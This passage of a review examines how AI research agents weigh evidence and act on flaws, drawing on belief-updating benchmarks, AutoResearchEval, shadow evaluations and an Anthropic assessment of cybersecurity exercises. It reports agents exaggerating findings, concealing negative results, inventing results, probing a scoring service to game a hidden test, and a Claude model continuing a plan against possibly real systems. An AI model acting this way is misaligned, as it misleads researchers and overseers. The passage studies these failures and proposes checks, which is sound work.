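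The 936 agents were also weakest at interpretation. Maier reports that 68% of the 552 abstracts with null results treated a non-significant result as proof of no effect. Suppose a new method raises true accuracy from 60% to 70%, and an agent tests the old and new methods on 100 separate questions each. The difference will be statistically significant only about a third of the time. The rest of the time, an agent that concluded the method had no effect would be wrong, even though a critic that reran the code would confirm every number.

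The withdrawn submission may be an example of this. Both of its accuracy figures would fit a 48-question test, with 44 correct answers before the agent removed the leak and 31 afterwards. On a test that small, a score of 64.6% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The leak invalidated the original result, but the new score would not show that the method had failed.

A null result can also come from a fault in the experimental setup. Some of the agents plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which a server returns when it refuses requests because it has received too many, and interpreted them as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself. The plot matched the data, but a positive control would probably have exposed the fault.

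Software can require a confidence interval with every null result, so that readers can see which effects the data rule out. An interval from −1 to +1 percentage points rules out any large effect, while one from −5 to +15 leaves open both a substantial gain and a loss. The code and data don't show whether a gain of one point would matter, because that depends on what the method is for.

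## Do research agents change their conclusions when the evidence goes against them?

A rerun can confirm an agent's results without showing whether they influenced its conclusion. To find out how agents treat evidence, Ríos-García and colleagues ran them more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains and examined the reasoning in a sample of the runs.

Four of the domains mainly required the agent to carry out a known procedure, such as simulating a material or operating an atomic force microscope. Three required it to infer something hidden: the structure of a molecule from its spectra, the metal ions in a solution, or the layout of a resistor network from measurements between pairs of points. Planning the synthesis of a molecule fell in between.

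The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. Each model ran in two simple scaffolds. One, called ReAct, has the model write out its reasoning along with each action, and the other only passes the model's requests to the tools. The best agents got nearly full marks on some of the guided procedures, but none reached 60% on the hardest versions of the ion and spectra tasks.

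### How a trajectory becomes a graph

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labelled the steps of the sampled trajectories, using labels such as hypothesis, judgement and commitment. A judgement interprets a result, and a commitment is a refusal to revise an answer that the evidence does not yet fully support. In a second pass, Claude linked the steps. A link can connect a test to its result, a result to a hypothesis it contradicts, or a hypothesis to a revised version of it. Claude had to support every label and link with a quotation.

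A program then searched these graphs for predefined patterns. It counted an agent as having ignored a result if no link led from that result to a later step, and as never having updated its beliefs if no hypothesis was linked to a revised version.

In one run, Claude proposed an isopropyl ester and simulated its spectrum. The simulation had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum had one from three. Claude wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", which creates a link in the graph from the evidence to the hypothesis it contradicts. But Claude then attributed the mismatch to errors in the simulation and submitted the isopropyl ester as its answer, so the graph contains a contradiction but no revision.

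The table gives the percentage of each model's trajectories that contained each pattern.

| Pattern | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored evidence | 81 | 77 | 35 |
| Never updated a belief | 57 | 78 | 82 |
| Revised a hypothesis after a refutation | 41 | 21 | 13 |
| Left a contradiction unresolved | 23 | 24 | 8 |
| Made a claim without testing it | 48 | 44 | 72 |

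Overall, the agents ignored evidence in 68% of trajectories, never updated a belief in 71%, and revised a hypothesis after a refutation in 26%. They tested one hypothesis in several independent ways in only 7%.

### What the percentages count

The agents revised their output in response to contradictory evidence in 26% of trajectories. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reported that they did so only 26% of the time, which is easy to misread as the share of refutations that led to a revision. An agent whose first hypothesis was correct had nothing to revise. Claude revised a hypothesis after a refutation in 41% of its trajectories and left a contradiction unresolved in 23%, so it seems to have responded to many of the contradictions it met, although one trajectory can contain both patterns.

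The 68% also needs careful interpretation because, as Science News explains, it means that the agent ignored evidence at least once. The labelling instructions treat every tool output as evidence, which would include a message confirming that a file was saved. This may be why the rate was higher on procedural tasks (82%) than on tasks that required inference (60%). Claude also tended to make more tool calls than the other models, so it had more chances to ignore a result.

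The labelling method probably overstates the failures. Claude was told to leave out a link if it was unsure, and it read 20 messages at a time, so evidence that an agent used much later could appear unused. Experts who reviewed 25 trajectories agreed with 95.7% of the labels. But they seem to have judged only the labels Claude assigned, and evidence counts as ignored when a link is missing. In one published example, the agent supposedly never used a list of 20 candidate molecules, yet it wrote that it was "looking back at the isomers list" before it tried one.

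The graphs also miss updates that an agent doesn't state, and any case where it becomes more confident in a hypothesis without rewording it. The exact figures are uncertain too, because one paragraph in the paper's appendix gives the rate of revision after refutation as 4% for Claude and 1% for GPT-4o, far below the 41% and 21% in the paper's table.

All three models are now old, and the GPT-4o version is from August 2024. Claude, the best performer, also revised its hypotheses most often, so newer models may do better. Science News noted that agents built on reasoning models had not yet been tested. GPT-OSS-120B does write reasoning before it answers, and it revised least, but 41% of its trajectories contained malformed responses.

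### The model, the scaffold and the steps so far

Ríos-García and colleagues also estimated what determines whether a run succeeds. They gave each model separate questions that tested its knowledge and reasoning in each domain, estimated its abilities from the answers, and used those estimates to predict its success on the full tasks. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation, the domain and difficulty of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

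These figures measure success, not whether agents revised their beliefs. They also compare two minimal scaffolds, so they don't show how much a more elaborate one could help. Because the labelled trajectories all came from ReAct, they cannot show whether agents in the other scaffold treated evidence differently.

In another experiment, the researchers started new runs with steps copied from earlier ones. On procedural tasks, one or two steps from a successful run were enough to raise the success rate. On the ion, spectra and synthesis tasks, the agents improved only when they received nearly the whole run, up to the last step or two. By then they already had most of the evidence and reasoning, so they had little left to infer.

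Inheriting steps from a failed run lowered an agent's success rate most when the run was nearly complete. On the ion and spectra tasks, agents in this situation succeeded at most 12% of the time, while agents building a machine-learning model still succeeded at least 40% of the time. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that wrong reasoning strongly anchors an agent. This is plausible, but the replay repeated each experiment for real, and the ion task allows only a limited volume of sample, so an agent that inherited a failed run may have had too little left to test another idea.

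### Evidence-grounded accuracy

Zhang and Li test agents on edited datasets, so they do not need to interpret an agent's reasoning. Their measure, evidence-grounded accuracy, gives credit for a correct answer only if the agent also changes its answer or reports insufficient data when the evidence is removed, and switches to the newly supported answer when the evidence is reversed.

On the question about endothelial cells, all 16 runs chose PECAM1 with the original data. When Zhang and Li deleted that gene, three runs reported that the data could not support an answer, although they still selected PECAM1 from the options. When they instead swapped its values with those of another gene, PAX7, five runs switched to PAX7. Accuracy on this question is 100%, but evidence-grounded accuracy is 19%, because only three of the 16 runs responded to both changes.

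The next table gives percentages for all 18 questions.

| Model | Correct with the data | Correct without the data | Followed reversed evidence | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 59 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 52 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 72 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 81 | 65 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94 | 80 | 63 | 35 |

The Claude agents averaged 95% accuracy but only 41% evidence-grounded accuracy. Random variation cannot explain much of the difference, because 98% of their answers stayed the same after edits that only reordered or renamed things. Haiku, the least accurate model, had the highest evidence-grounded accuracy, partly because it sometimes changed its answer after evidence was deleted without mentioning that anything was missing. Under a stricter measure that requires agents to mention the missing evidence,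 every agent scored between 17% and 28%.

Prior knowledge seems to be a large part of the problem. On ten questions about genes, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name with a meaningless code in both the data and the question. The Claude agents' accuracy without the data fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing, but their accuracy with the data hardly changed, so they could do the analysis. With the names replaced, they followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs instead of 58%, and their evidence-grounded accuracy rose from 39% to 69%.

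An agent that keeps its answer may still be reasoning well. Suppose it is 99% sure from earlier research that PECAM1 marks endothelial cells, and that mix-ups make 5% of datasets point to the wrong gene. A contradictory dataset should reduce the odds from 99:1 to about 5:1 (99 × 0.05/0.95), which leaves the agent 84% sure. The question is also about which marker "was used" in a published study, and editing the data does not change that.

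But a scientist who distrusted the data for this reason would report the conflict, and most runs that kept the old answer did not mention any conflict. The agents also followed reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, only slightly more often than reversals overall (67% against 61%).

The agents sometimes became less confident even when they did not change their answers. The Claude agents' average stated confidence fell from 90 out of 100 with the original data to 69 after a deletion and 77 after a reversal. When Zhang and Li added an option for insufficient data, the agents chose the old answer after a deletion less than half as often as they had without it. The original options had therefore hidden some of their doubts. The extra option did not help after a reversal, where the evidence does support an answer.

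### Updating when the task asks for it

Language models can weigh evidence correctly in simpler settings. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented proteins that no model could have seen in training. They gave each model every protein's starting probability, the statistical distribution of its properties and some experimental results, then asked for the updated probabilities.

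One example starts with four equally probable proteins, and the experiment measures a property at −1.4657. The probability density at this value is 0.354 for Xylocorein, 0.012 for Nebulase and almost zero for the other two. Because the starting probabilities are equal, they cancel out, and the probability of Xylocorein is 0.354 / (0.354 + 0.012) = 0.967. Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, gave 0.643 with its reasoning mode off and 0.967 with it on.

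Reasoning models stayed close to the exact answer through all six experiments in these invented worlds. Filbry and colleagues also had models play twenty questions. They compared each model's beliefs about the hidden animal with the model's own judgements of how well each animal fitted each answer. The best model's beliefs stayed mostly consistent with its judgements for up to ten questions.

Some problems have no exact formula and need a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this but, when it couldn't run code, it reported results from a simulation it had never run. It gave one protein a probability of 85% when the true figure was 26%. Once it could run Python, it wrote a correct simulation and came close to the right answer for all four proteins.

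The models were much less consistent across separate conversations than within one. For nearly every model and rule of probability that Filbry and colleagues tested, probabilities from different conversations contradicted one another more than half of the time. For example, the chances of mutually exclusive outcomes might add up to more than 100%. Within a single conversation, Gemini broke the rules in 10% of cases and Gemma in one of 30. A research system that splits its work among several agents, or compresses its log, may lose the consistency of a single conversation unless it stores its probabilities.

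### Why a long investigation is harder

Filbry and colleagues gave the models the hypotheses and the probability of each result under each hypothesis, then asked directly for an update. During an investigation, an agent has to supply the hypotheses and probabilities itself and recognise that an update is due. The agent in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* recorded no updates when it ran without its protocol.

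The agent that submitted the isopropyl ester misjudged the evidence against that molecule. It assumed that simulation errors could produce the mismatch even if the molecule was correct. Under this assumption, the mismatch was weak evidence, so even an exact calculation would barely have changed the agent's belief and would not have prevented the wrong answer.

Using invented proteins also prevented prior knowledge from competing with the evidence, much as hiding the gene names did. Agents rarely have this advantage in real research, because they usually know something about their subject and have already argued for one explanation by the time a contrary result arrives.

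Comparing an agent's average confidence before and after tests can help detect whether it is arguing itself into its first opinion. Suppose it is 70% sure of a hypothesis and runs a test that is positive 80% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 20% of the time if it is false. A positive result should raise its confidence to 90%, and a negative one should lower it to 37%. The probability of a positive result is 62% and of a negative one 38%, so its average confidence after the test should still be about 70% (0.62 × 0.90 + 0.38 × 0.37).

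If people update correctly, they can't expect their confidence to rise on average, because anyone who expected that should already be more confident. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses departures from this rule to measure belief entrenchment, the tendency to update towards what one already leans towards, whatever the evidence. It compares a model's belief at the start of its reasoning with its belief at the end. A model that regularly ends up surer of its first opinion fails the test, even if each step of its reasoning looks sensible.

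### An assumption that survived the evidence

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of several cybersecurity exercises in which Claude models acted on a false assumption about their surroundings. Their prompts stated that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Two of the models decided that it was a simulation.

One of these was Claude Mythos 5, whose run lasted almost 1,900 actions. After finding several real domains, it wrote, "This is a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". Anthropic later showed each tool output from the run to separate copies of the model, without the earlier conversation, and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs pointed to a real system. During the run, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion in only 1% of its actions.

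The second model, which Anthropic has not released, did test whether the internet was real. It found mixed evidence, including genuine security certificates and some replies that seemed too fast for a real network, and wrongly concluded that it was in a complete replica. It treated 31% of the evidence as pointing to the real internet, while separate copies of the model judged that 66% did. When Anthropic replayed this part of the run, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time.

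These gaps are partly reasonable. The copies had not read that they were in an exercise without internet access, and they answered a direct question that nobody had asked the original models. A perfect replica would also produce the same outputs as the real internet. But that is a reason to look for a test that would distinguish the two, and Mythos 5 never systematically looked for one. It treated signs that the internet was real as proof that the simulation was realistic, so hardly any result could have counted against its assumption.

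Mythos 5's answers also changed over the run. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to its plan, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. The figure fell to about 15% within 200 actions and was later close to zero. It rose again to about 40% after the scaffold compressed the conversation for the second time, which suggests that the model's accumulated reasoning had been lowering the figure. However, the first compression had no such effect.

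Anthropic suspects that momentum contributed to the bias. When it inserted a reminder of the task's limits immediately before the model's next step, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time. When the model had taken three turns since the reminder, it stopped only 40% of the time.

It is hard to know what the models believed. In July, Anthropic accepted their written reasoning as evidence that they believed in the simulation, but it now considers that claim too strong. The models' later admissions are no more reliable. The unreleased model conceded at least some bias every time Anthropic asked, but in asking, Anthropic accused it of explaining away evidence, and models often give in when challenged, even without new information.

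Anthropic also edited the evidence to test its effect. At one point in the run, clearer signs of a real system raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but did not significantly change what it did next. The model abandoned its original plan in every replay only when a tool output stated outright that the machine was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan in 22% of the replays.

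## Do research agents act on the flaws they find?

Research agents often find flaws in their own papers and leave them unfixed. Fei and colleagues built AutoResearchEval, the benchmark that includes the forecasting run with the broken LSTM. In 660 of the benchmark's 800 runs (82.5%), the agent identified a severe flaw in its final self-review and delivered its conclusion without fixing it. Similarly, in Anthropic's replays, Claude Mythos 5 could write that its target might be real and still carry on with its plan.

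### Forty-five kinds of failure

In Fei and colleagues' study, experts read complete runs without a preset checklist and wrote down whatever went wrong. They then grouped and split their notes until further reading produced no new kinds of failure, ending with 45 patterns. Most patterns belong to one stage of research, such as planning or writing, but eight span several stages, as when an early error corrupts everything after it. Each pattern also has one of four root causes: claims that do not match the evidence, shallow thinking or a failure to change course, misleading or invalid methods, and engineering faults.

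The average run contained 16 of the 45 patterns. Engineering faults made up only 7.9% of the total, so the agents could mostly get their code to work. The table gives the share of runs that contained each of several other patterns.

| Pattern | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Found a severe flaw in the self-review but did not fix it | 82.5% |
| Exaggerated findings while concealing negative results | 78.1% |
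| Drew a conclusion that the method did not support | 77.5% |
| Ran code that differed from the method in the report | 72.1% |
| Missed a fatal flaw in the final checks | 62.8% |
| Acknowledged contrary evidence but ignored it in the conclusion | 60.8% |
| Invented results | 15.6% |
| Raised a false objection to its own work | 0.4% |

The last row is surprising because critics that review other people's papers raise many false alarms. The difference may be that the agents' self-reviews had to name only the weakest point, which left little room for mistaken objections. An agent that had acted on its own criticism would rarely have wasted its time.

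Better self-reviews did not lead agents to correct severe flaws much more often. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a superficial self-review in 18 of its 100 runs, compared with 60 for the much weaker GPT-5 mini. But Opus still left a severe flaw uncorrected in 84 runs, compared with 87 for GPT-5 mini.

These figures count runs that contained at least one uncorrected flaw, so they do not reveal what share of the flaws the agents fixed. Agents did correct themselves while they worked. One Claude Sonnet 5 agent timed its training code on artificial data, repeated the measurement on real data and more than halved its estimate of the speed. (It then ended its turn before the training had finished, and delivered nothing.)

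### How far to trust the 82.5%

The judge that labelled the runs is an agent built on Claude Opus 5, and it reads the code and logs as well as the report. Some logs exceed four million characters, so it searches them with a special tool. It can also rerun short calculations. Access to the code matters because many faults can't be detected from the report alone. In one run on weather forecasting, the research agent reported an error of 37.9 metres in the predicted height of a pressure level. Its code had divided by the number of latitudes (121) instead of longitudes (240), which inflated the error by a factor of √(240/121), or about 1.41. The correct figure was about 26.9 metres.

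On the 50 runs that experts had also labelled, the judge agreed with them about 92.1% of the labels. This sounds better than it is, because any one run lacks most of the patterns, and two people who labelled at random would often agree that a pattern was absent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

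The judge's kappa of 0.75 implies a chance agreement of about 68%, since (0.921 − 0.684) / (1 − 0.684) = 0.75. The judge therefore achieved three quarters of the possible improvement over chance. The model that read only the transcript had a kappa of just 0.53, even though it agreed with the experts on 84.6% of the labels.

The headline figure deserves less confidence than this average because Fei and colleagues treat all the patterns in its category (shallow thinking and failure to change course) as less reliable. A judge can establish that a report contradicts a file by comparing the two, but deciding whether a flaw was severe or just an ordinary limitation takes judgement.

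The design of the task also raised the figure. The published prompt required the agent to finish with a peer review that named the weakest point in its argument and the evidence that would change the verdict, but it did not require the agent to repair anything. Every study has a weakest point, and human researchers often admit theirs in good papers and leave it unresolved. The judge, however, was instructed to treat a flaw that the agent named but did not correct as a problem. An agent could therefore follow its instructions exactly and still receive the label.

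The judge also normally had to list at least 28 problems per run, including three in the self-review stage, or an automated checker would send its analysis back. This could have led it to pad the list, although a separate step didn't have to assign every problem to a pattern. On the 50 shared runs, 85.4% of the judge's labels matched the experts', and it found 80.7% of the experts' labels, so it marked slightly fewer failures than they did. But the experts used the same rubric, so they may have been just as strict about what an agent should fix.

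But the prompt also told agents to hedge their conclusions if the evidence was weak. Many did not even do this, and some of the flaws they left in place were clear-cut.

### Repairs that the agents could have made

The agent in the forecasting run could have added a fair comparison with one line of code, but it did not. It also left the 22.4% in the abstract, though removing it would have required no computation. This may be partly because the agent wrote the abstract first and the review last, and had no later step for revising the abstract.

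In a chemistry run that is harder to excuse, Claude Opus 4.8 calculated that a reaction favoured one mirror-image form of its product by about 2.0 kcal/mol, while an otherwise identical control showed no preference. In its review, the agent noted that the control had sampled exactly the same arrangements for both forms, so it was bound to show no preference. It also noted that individual energies varied by about 9 kcal/mol and that one random seed had produced the opposite result. The conclusion still described the difference as "robust", and the benchmark's automated grader gave it full marks.

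Some flaws would have taken much more work to fix. An agent using GLM-5.2 built an artificial dataset to test whether a model benefits from combining text with other signals, and concluded that it does not. In its review, the agent noted that how it had built the data might have left nothing for any such model to gain. It would have needed to build new data or find real data to fix this. It could still have limited its conclusion to the dataset it had made, but it reported that the general claim was refuted.

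It is not always clear whether an agent has neglected a flaw. In one task, the score was the average improvement over a reference method across six subproblems. One agent identified a subproblem with a score of −12.1 as its main weakness, tried once more to improve it, and then spent its effort on a subproblem where it already beat the reference. That raised the average by only 0.07, from −2.03 to −1.96, whereas halving the −12.1 would have raised it by about 1.0. Fei and colleagues argue that the agent diagnosed the problem correctly but then misplaced its effort. However, the agent had already raised the weak subproblem's score from −56.5 and had concluded, perhaps too soon, that the available data allowed little further progress.

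Earlier agents often missed the problem entirely. Developers who ran four machine-learning ideas through a system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Code found that it declared success despite obvious failures. It treated an error of exactly zero, or a placeholder in place of the reward signal, as confirmation of its hypothesis. In one project, it went on to test a hypothesis even though its baseline performed 95% below established results. The agent in the forecasting run had a similarly weak baseline but noticed that something was wrong with it.

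### The metacognitive loop

Fei and colleagues trace most of the failures to the lack of a "metacognitive loop", a cycle in which they expect a human researcher to check a result against the evidence, revise whatever does not hold up, and ask whether the method was sound. An agent can fail at any of these steps. It may never compare its report with its own files, or it may find a flaw and not act on it. It may also reach the requested result by an illegitimate method without questioning that method, like the agent that copied the solution to a differential equation from the task's documentation.

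This description fits the runs well, but there is little evidence that the three failures share one cause. Fei and colleagues attribute the deficit to the models because the same patterns appeared in all eight combinations of model and scaffold. But each model ran in only one scaffold, and six of the eight combinations used Claude Code. All the agents also worked through the same six stages, ending with the review. If this arrangement discourages repairs, it would do so for every model and produce much the same results.

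Fei and colleagues note that the system did not require any change to the report in response to the review. A rule that blocks flawed reports might alter the outcome without any change to the model, but they did not test this. They also do not report how much of the four-hour limit remained when the agents stopped, so a shortage of time could explain why some repairs were not made, though not the failure to delete a sentence.

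### Six days, $3,000 and fifteen rejections

Agents should do better with several days to respond to criticism if time is the main obstacle. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents that much time in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using a method they call shadow evaluation. They take the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, ask an agent to answer it, and have the paper's authors grade the result. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same problem.

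They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS. One was about whether developers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was about a detector that, without access to the correct answers, raises an alarm when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data.

Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question in an open-source scaffold called OpenClaw. It had 120 hours, which the team later extended by 24, $3,000 in API credits for calls to the model, and a separate computing budget. It could send drafts to a reviewer that saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form, and it also had access to three outside AI reviewers.

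The agents handled the engineering without help, apart from one bug in the scaffold that the team had to fix. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results, giving the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1 out of 6.

The agents' own reviewer had rejected them too. Over fifteen rounds it never once recommended acceptance, and its final reviews contained many of the objections that the experts later made:

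| Paper | Expert's objection | Agent's own final review |
|---|---|---|
| Personality | The agent seems to have hand-picked the traits | The traits are hand-picked and make for the easiest possible case |
| Personality | Counting words typical of a trait may be a circular way to measure it | A fixed word list may measure topic instead of verbosity |
| Personality | Heavy hedging obscures what the agent did and found | A 40-line block of hedges argues with imaginary reviewers |
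| Detector | A few failed attempts cannot show that no method works | Six failed statistics do not establish that there is no advantage |
| Detector | The paper makes no original positive contribution | The result largely confirms what people already expected |

The reviewer's verdicts are weaker evidence of good judgement than they seem, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would have the same record, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. Its specific objections are more impressive, but it listed the most damaging ones alongside many minor complaints, and the agents gave them all similar weight. Its usual verdict of "weak reject" was also milder than the experts' verdicts.

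The agents also trusted the most lenient reviewer too much. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which could barely tell accepted human papers from rejected ones in the ResearchArena tests, recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents cited this recommendation in their final reports, although the other reviewers had been far more critical.

### Caveats in place of repairs

Unlike most of the agents in AutoResearchEval, these two responded to criticism. After scoring 3 out of 10 in its first review, the agent on the personality question ran the stronger experiments the reviewer had asked for. It later compared its method with a rival one on an equal training budget, and the result overturned its main claim. The agent on the detector question found a statistical error in a result that would have reversed its conclusion.

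But neither agent changed its overall approach. When a review criticised the foundations of the work, the agent usually added caveats or made a smaller claim. David Africa, who co-wrote the original personality paper, noticed that each time the agent gave up a hypothesis, it turned to a narrower and duller one.

The detector paper shows how an agent can fail to act on a flaw it has found. The agent tried six approaches in the first fourteen hours, and all of them failed. With more than a hundred hours left, it could reasonably have looked for a seventh approach, tested the six more thoroughly, or reported only that these six had failed in its experiments. The last option would have been honest and easy to defend, but of limited interest. Instead, the agent argued that no detector of the kind it had been looking for could work. Its own reviewer identified the gap in this argument, but the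 agent kept the claim and added a careful list of limitations. Viet Nguyen, the lead author of the original detector paper, praised the paper's honesty about its limits but gave it the lowest possible score.

Narrowing a claim is often the right response to a flaw. If an agent cannot obtain better data, it should claim only what its data support. But nearly any objection can be met by claiming less, so an agent that routinely does this may end up with a paper that is accurate but does not answer the question. The caveats also made the papers harder to read. The experts gave them 1 and 2 out of 4 for clarity, and Africa complained specifically about the hedging.

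Limited resources do not explain the choice. Both agents finished with more than half of their API credits unspent, and the agent on the personality question had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The instructions may have contributed, because the agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had failed to find an answer. A negative result with many caveats was one of the few ways left to finish.

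### A second model and the limits of two cases

To test whether the problems came from OpenClaw or Claude, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold for agents. Whenever the agent stopped early, another copy of the model reviewed the paper, and the scaffold gave the agent that review and had it continue. The agent again received negative reviews, ran experiments that were too small, and made no original contribution. However, it found a real dataset with shifts over time or between groups, whereas the Claude agents had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts.

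This run failed partly because it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, and had only a few hundred dollars for writing and revising the paper. Its small experiments may therefore reflect bad budgeting more than an unwillingness to start again. The repeat also covered only one of the two questions.

Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents respond this way. The graders were also co-authors of the shadow evaluation, knew that an AI had written the papers, and had already chosen their own approaches to the same problems. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary by two members of the team, acknowledges that they are known for their position in the debate on whether AI will rapidly improve itself, and that this could influence the research. The team published the expert reviews so that others can check the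 verdicts. The low scores still seem well founded, because the reviews identify specific faults and the agents' own reviewer had found many of them.

Cong Lu, who helped to create The AI Scientist, had a different objection. According to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news story, he thought that the scaffold had too few guardrails and that a more restrictive one would easily solve some of the problems. After its pilot runs, the team asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold, but none of the changes seemed to address the main failures. According to the same story, the team was still working on the scaffold in August and was also testing better models.

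### Did the agents hide their failures?

The two groups seem to disagree about how honestly Claude Opus 4.8 reports its research. In AutoResearchEval, the model exaggerated its findings while concealing negative results in 86 of its 100 runs. Kirgis and colleagues studied the same model and found no evidence that it hid or misrepresented experiments or data to make its conclusions more compelling. They were surprised that the agents did the opposite, giving up the marketable claims they started with in favour of negative results. Luck is unlikely to explain the difference, because if every run had an 86% chance of concealment, the chance of two runs both being clean would be 2% (0.14 × 0.14).

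Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. Kirgis and colleagues looked for reward hacking, which they limited to papers that deceive the reviewer into giving a high score for an attractive but unsupported result. The pattern in AutoResearchEval is much broader. In one example, a DeepSeek agent reported a 9.8-fold improvement in object detection. The score had risen from 0.015 to 0.15 out of a maximum of 1, so neither detector was usable. The agent disclosed that both scores were low but presented the ratio as the reliable finding. This is misleading, but the agent did not hide the data.

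The detector paper would probably also fail this broad standard, because its claim that no such method works goes far beyond what six unsuccessful attempts can show. Some of Kirgis's collaborators argued that settling on a negative result so early was similar to reward hacking. The findings on fabrication, however, are close. Fei and colleagues recorded invented results in only three of Opus 4.8's 100 runs.

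The scaffolds probably account for some of the remaining difference. In the shadow evaluations, a reviewer challenged unsupported claims while the agent could still remove them, and the main agent had instructions to double-check its helpers' work. Helpers invented or misrepresented results five times, and the main agent caught all five cases before they reached the final draft. In AutoResearchEval, by contrast, an agent wrote its own review at the end of a run of at most four hours, and no second agent checked its claims. The alphaXiv agents that withdrew their flawed work also did so after others had criticised or warned them.

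The tasks also differed. Thirty of the 100 tasks in AutoResearchEval had a numerical target, which an agent can exploit. One agent using GLM-5.2 called the scoring service 128 times while adjusting its thresholds to get the best result on the hidden test. The shadow evaluations had no such target, and an agent gained little by overstating a result to a reviewer that kept rejecting its papers.

Finally, the two groups read the runs differently. An AI judge with a quota of problems to find searched each AutoResearchEval run for every kind of fault. Kirgis's team spent over a hundred hours on the logs of a few long runs, with some help from AI, and may have missed subtler selective reporting. Fei and colleagues have released all their trajectories, and Kirgis and colleagues have released the logs for the personality paper, so other researchers could label both using the same definitions and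 see how much of the disagreement remains.

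## Can the gap be closed by rules, by training or only by outside checks?

The agent in the forecasting run called its own main finding uninterpretable, but its scaffold still let it deliver the finding. A stricter scaffold could reject such a report. Developers could also train models to act on criticism, or rely less on self-critique and more on external checks, whose results the agent does not control.

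### A gate on the report

A report gate is software that will not accept a final report while a serious flaw remains on record. In the forecasting run, it could work like this:

1. The agent's self-review has to enter each flaw in a fixed format. Here the entry would state that the LSTM has an R² of 0.076, that values above 0.6 are typical, and that the 22.4% margin depends on this baseline.
2. The software finds the open entry and rejects the report.
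3. The agent either retrains the LSTM or removes the margin from the report.
4. The software closes the entry if the logs contain an LSTM run with an R² above 0.6 and the report uses its result, or if the margin no longer appears anywhere.

The argument for a gate is that agents have often already done the hard part, which is finding the flaw. In 82.5% of their runs, Fei and colleagues recorded a severe flaw that the agent had found but not corrected, though they did not test a gate. Ríos-García and colleagues attributed only 1.5% of the explained variation in success to the scaffold, but both of their scaffolds were minimal.

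There is some evidence that enforced rules can change how agents work. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) describes Station, an environment in which several agents do research side by side. Two of its rules are meant to stop agents from drifting towards easy questions. Each agent has to submit a proposal to a Supervisor agent and keep to it for a fixed period. The software also pauses each agent every 50 steps for a self-assessment, which is written by GPT-5.5 even if the agent normally uses a different model.

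In one task, the agents had to rediscover 11 findings from a paper they had not seen. They recovered an average of 75.8% with both rules and 57.9% with neither, a difference of about two findings. Du and Chung removed the two rules together, so it is unclear which one helped. The rules also reward persistence, which is different from fixing flaws. After 71.7% of the self-assessments, the agents ran experiments that deepened or validated what they were already doing. That may be good judgement, or the self-assessments may seldom have changed anything.

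More rules can also make research worse. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that their agents did worse with a fixed order of planning, coding, testing and analysis than with no set order. The fixed order pushed agents into full-scale experiments before they had tested the underlying idea in small ones. This observation comes from development runs rather than a controlled comparison. A gate would also interfere less than a fixed order, because it acts only when the agent tries to finish.

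A gate can act only on flaws that somebody has recorded. Suppose the agent repairs the LSTM and the GAM still wins. A simple table of the average energy load for each hour of the week might beat both models, but if nobody thinks of that comparison, the flaw goes unrecorded and the report passes. The gate also makes deleting a claim easier than investigating it, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied already tended to respond to criticism by claiming less.

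An agent could also satisfy the gate by criticising itself less. It might write that its data come from only one building but leave out the broken baseline. This can happen without any plan to deceive if developers train the agent on runs that finish successfully. Runs with mild self-reviews will finish more often, so training will favour them. The share of runs with a recorded but uncorrected flaw could then fall to zero while the papers remained just as bad. A fair test of a gate would therefore have outsiders count the flaws in the finished papers.

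A separate critic could write the entries instead, but its false alarms would block sound reports. The agent would need a way to contest objections, for example by testing them with a script.

### Training a model to correct itself

Training might reduce the number of rules needed. The obvious method is to have a model imitate examples of good corrections. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on mathematics problems. The table gives percentages of all problems.

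| Training examples | First attempt correct | Second attempt correct | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
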